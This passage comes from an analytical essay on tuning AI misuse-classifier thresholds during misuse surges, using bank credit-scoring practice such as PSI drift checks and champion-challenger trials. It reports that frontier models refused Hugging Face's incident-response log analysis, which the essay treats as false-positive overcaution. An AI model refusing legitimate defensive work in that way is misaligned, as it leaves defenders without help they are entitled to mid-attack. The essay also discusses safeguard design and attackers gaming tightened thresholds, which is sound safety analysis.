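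At least one company has had its defensive work blocked in this way, although by ordinary safeguards and not a surge threshold. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July intrusion at the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. An autonomous system of AI agents moved through several of its internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face first tried to use frontier models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but they blocked the requests because, in the company's words, their guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware and finished in hours what would usually take days. According to Fortune (2026), the switch to a Chinese model attracted more attention than the attack.

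Hugging Face did not name the models that refused. Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers are not meant to block benign uses such as log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart to see how it works. By that standard, the refusals were false positives, whichever developer's models they came from. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident. Large technology companies can do that more easily than hospitals or small towns can.

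Suppose the simulation also includes defenders, with incident responders sending 1,000 of every million requests in a surge. Their scores average 2, closer to the attackers' average than to ordinary users'. Tightening the threshold from 2.27 to 1.50 raises the number of their requests blocked from about 395 to 691, but prevents about 16 or 17 misses. If each blocked responder does as much harm as 370 ordinary false blocks, tightening no longer reduces total harm. One delayed response could plausibly do that much harm, since 370 false blocks together do less than 4% of the harm of a miss.

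The usual reply is that developers can exempt defenders through verified access. If the developer had already exempted 80% of these responders, tightening the threshold would be worthwhile until blocking one of the remaining responders did as much harm as about 1,850 ordinary false blocks. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved defenders fewer classifier refusals for work such as finding vulnerabilities, but still restricts requests that could enable real-world harm.

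That reply holds only where the programmes apply, and in July 2026 they had gaps. The security company PromptArmor noted that Anthropic's cyber verification programme covered its Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable 5, and that security teams had reported blocks even on models with relaxed safeguards. Using Fable 5 also meant letting Anthropic log conversations and have people review them, which many organisations cannot accept when the data include passwords and customer records. PromptArmor sells security products, but these are practical obstacles that a looser threshold would not remove. A team that discovers an intrusion on a Saturday night also needs to have passed the checks already, so a developer that plans to tighten its threshold during surges should enrol defenders in calm periods.

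### Noticing that something has changed

While banks wait to see who defaults, they check whether their current applicants still resemble the people in the data behind the scorecard. The most common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides applicants into bands and compares each band's share now, P, with its original share, q:

PSI = sum over all bands of (P − q) × ln(P / q)

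In this hypothetical example, applicants have moved towards lower scores.

| Score band | Original share | Share now | Contribution to the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 50% | 35% | 0.054 |

The total is about 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* that this rule has little statistical basis. It ignores the sample size and the number of bands, and the index becomes infinite if a band that used to contain people is now empty. Ordinary significance tests, when the sample is large, detect shifts too small to matter. With 100,000 applicants, a shift from 50% to 50.5% men is statistically significant but makes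 no practical difference.

The PSI would not detect the surge in the simulation because harmful requests are too rare to change the overall distribution noticeably. If the developer used two bands, one on each side of the calm threshold, the tenfold rise in misuse would produce a PSI of about 0.0000004.

A surge shows more clearly in the highest scores. About 33 requests per million score above 4 in calm periods, nearly all of them harmless, compared with about 48 in a surge. For a service with a million requests a day, the weekly count would rise from about 233 to 333, far more than chance would explain. du Pisanie and colleagues also review a measure based on the largest proportional change in any band, which here would be 43%. They warn that small bands can trigger it too easily, but that sensitivity is useful for misuse detection because most of the evidence is in the small band of highest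 scores. The measure would still give false alarms, for example when a security company with unusual but legitimate requests signs up, so a jump in the count should prompt an audit and not set the threshold directly.

The PSI is more useful for protecting the false-positive rate, because a change in ordinary traffic can change that rate even if the threshold stays the same. A developer that compared scores from its calibration sample with scores from live traffic would immediately see a mismatch as large as the one Tehabsim and colleagues found between curated prompts and real users' prompts. Neither a bank nor a developer can tell from the index alone why the scores have changed.

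### Trying out a new threshold

Before changing a cut-off for everyone, a bank can run a champion-challenger trial. The OCC's *Retail Lending*, a handbook for US bank examiners, describes the champion as the strategy a bank currently applies to most accounts and the challengers as alternatives it tries on smaller groups at the same time. If a challenger does better, it becomes the champion.

AI developers could learn about false blocks very quickly this way, but they would learn about misses slowly. Suppose a service with a million requests a day tries the surge threshold on 1% of its traffic. It would block about 550 more harmless requests a day. It would catch one more harmful request about every six days during a surge, and one every two months in a calm period. A developer that judged the trial on its first month would clearly see the added false blocks but hardly any of the benefit.

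A developer can find out which requests a new threshold would block without running a trial. The classifier has already scored the requests, so reviewers can read a sample of those that fall between the old and new thresholds. A new classifier can run silently beside the old one, as Anthropic's did in its shadow deployment. A live trial is still useful for learning how users respond, such as whether they leave or rephrase their requests. The developer should assign whole accounts to each trial group, but misusers with several accounts may still find the group with the looser threshold.

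Banks also track overrides, where staff approve an applicant below the cut-off or decline one above it. The OCC measures these declines as a share of all applicants who score at or above the cut-off. Overrides can add useful information that the score lacks, but the FDIC warns that a high volume of them is "equivalent to having no cut-off score".

Exemptions for verified users are the closest equivalent at an AI company, because they take account of who is asking. But if a developer tightens its threshold in a surge and then exempts every large customer that complains, the stricter threshold may apply mainly to users without an account manager. The developer should record how much traffic is exempt and audit it separately, as a bank checks the results of its overrides.

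### When to tighten and when to loosen

Banks decide in advance what will trigger a policy review, such as a certain level of early missed payments. A developer could set two triggers for the misuse rate. In the simulation, the calm and surge thresholds perform equally well when about 1 request in 30,000 is harmful. The developer might tighten the threshold when its estimate rises above 1 in 20,000, loosen it when the estimate falls below 1 in 50,000, and otherwise leave it alone. This gap, called hysteresis, stops a noisy estimate from switching the threshold back and forth. It also keeps the wrong threshold in place for longer, so it is worthwhile only if the switching itself does harm, for instance by making customers' software fail unpredictably.

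A common proposal is to tighten thresholds quickly and loosen them slowly. Anthropic's plans are broadly consistent with this. For the most severe jailbreaks, it intends to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It doesn't specify what would lead it to remove the mitigations.

The simulation partly supports the proposal. A week's delay in tightening does nearly three times as much harm as a week's delay in loosening. The developer should use the surge threshold whenever it thinks the chance that a surge is under way is above 26%, whichever threshold it is using now. It should therefore tighten on fairly weak evidence and loosen only when it is at least 74% confident that the surge is over. This rule is already cautious because it accounts for the harm of a miss, so a developer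 that adds a waiting period "to be safe" counts that risk twice, unless it has another reason to wait. The strongest such reason is deterrence, since misuse may have fallen only because the threshold is tight.

Slow loosening also makes fast tightening harder to justify. Suppose an alarm would take a week to investigate. If the developer can loosen the threshold again as soon as the alarm proves false, tightening at once is worthwhile when the alarm has at least a 26% chance of being right. If loosening takes eight weeks, that chance must be at least 74%, and the developer would usually do better to wait for the investigation. If a system tightens quickly and loosens slowly, attackers could also send a burst of suspicious requests to make it block legitimate users for weeks.

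Even a correct decision to tighten the threshold can do more harm than good if the threshold stays tight after the surge ends. Tightening for a ten-week surge saves about 110,000 per million requests in each of those weeks, but over-blocking afterwards loses 38,600 a week. This cancels the gain after about 28 weeks, or in less than six weeks if the surge lasted only two.

Over-blocking can last for weeks, as when Anthropic took more than eight weeks after Fable 5's launch to relax its biology safeguards. That case did not involve a surge, and the delay came from retraining the classifier. Going back to an earlier threshold should be much quicker, because the developer has already tested it. But a developer that replaced its classifier during an emergency may have no earlier setting that still blocks the new attack.

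The proposal would be better if every emergency tightening had an end date. The developer could tighten at once for a week, then return to the earlier threshold unless an audit finds a real surge. If it does, the tighter threshold would stay until the developer is confident that the surge has passed. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) similarly allows a bank to use a model it needs urgently before validating it, but the bank should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing fast. An end date would also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep blocking, which matters because blocking may harm defenders in the middle of an attack.
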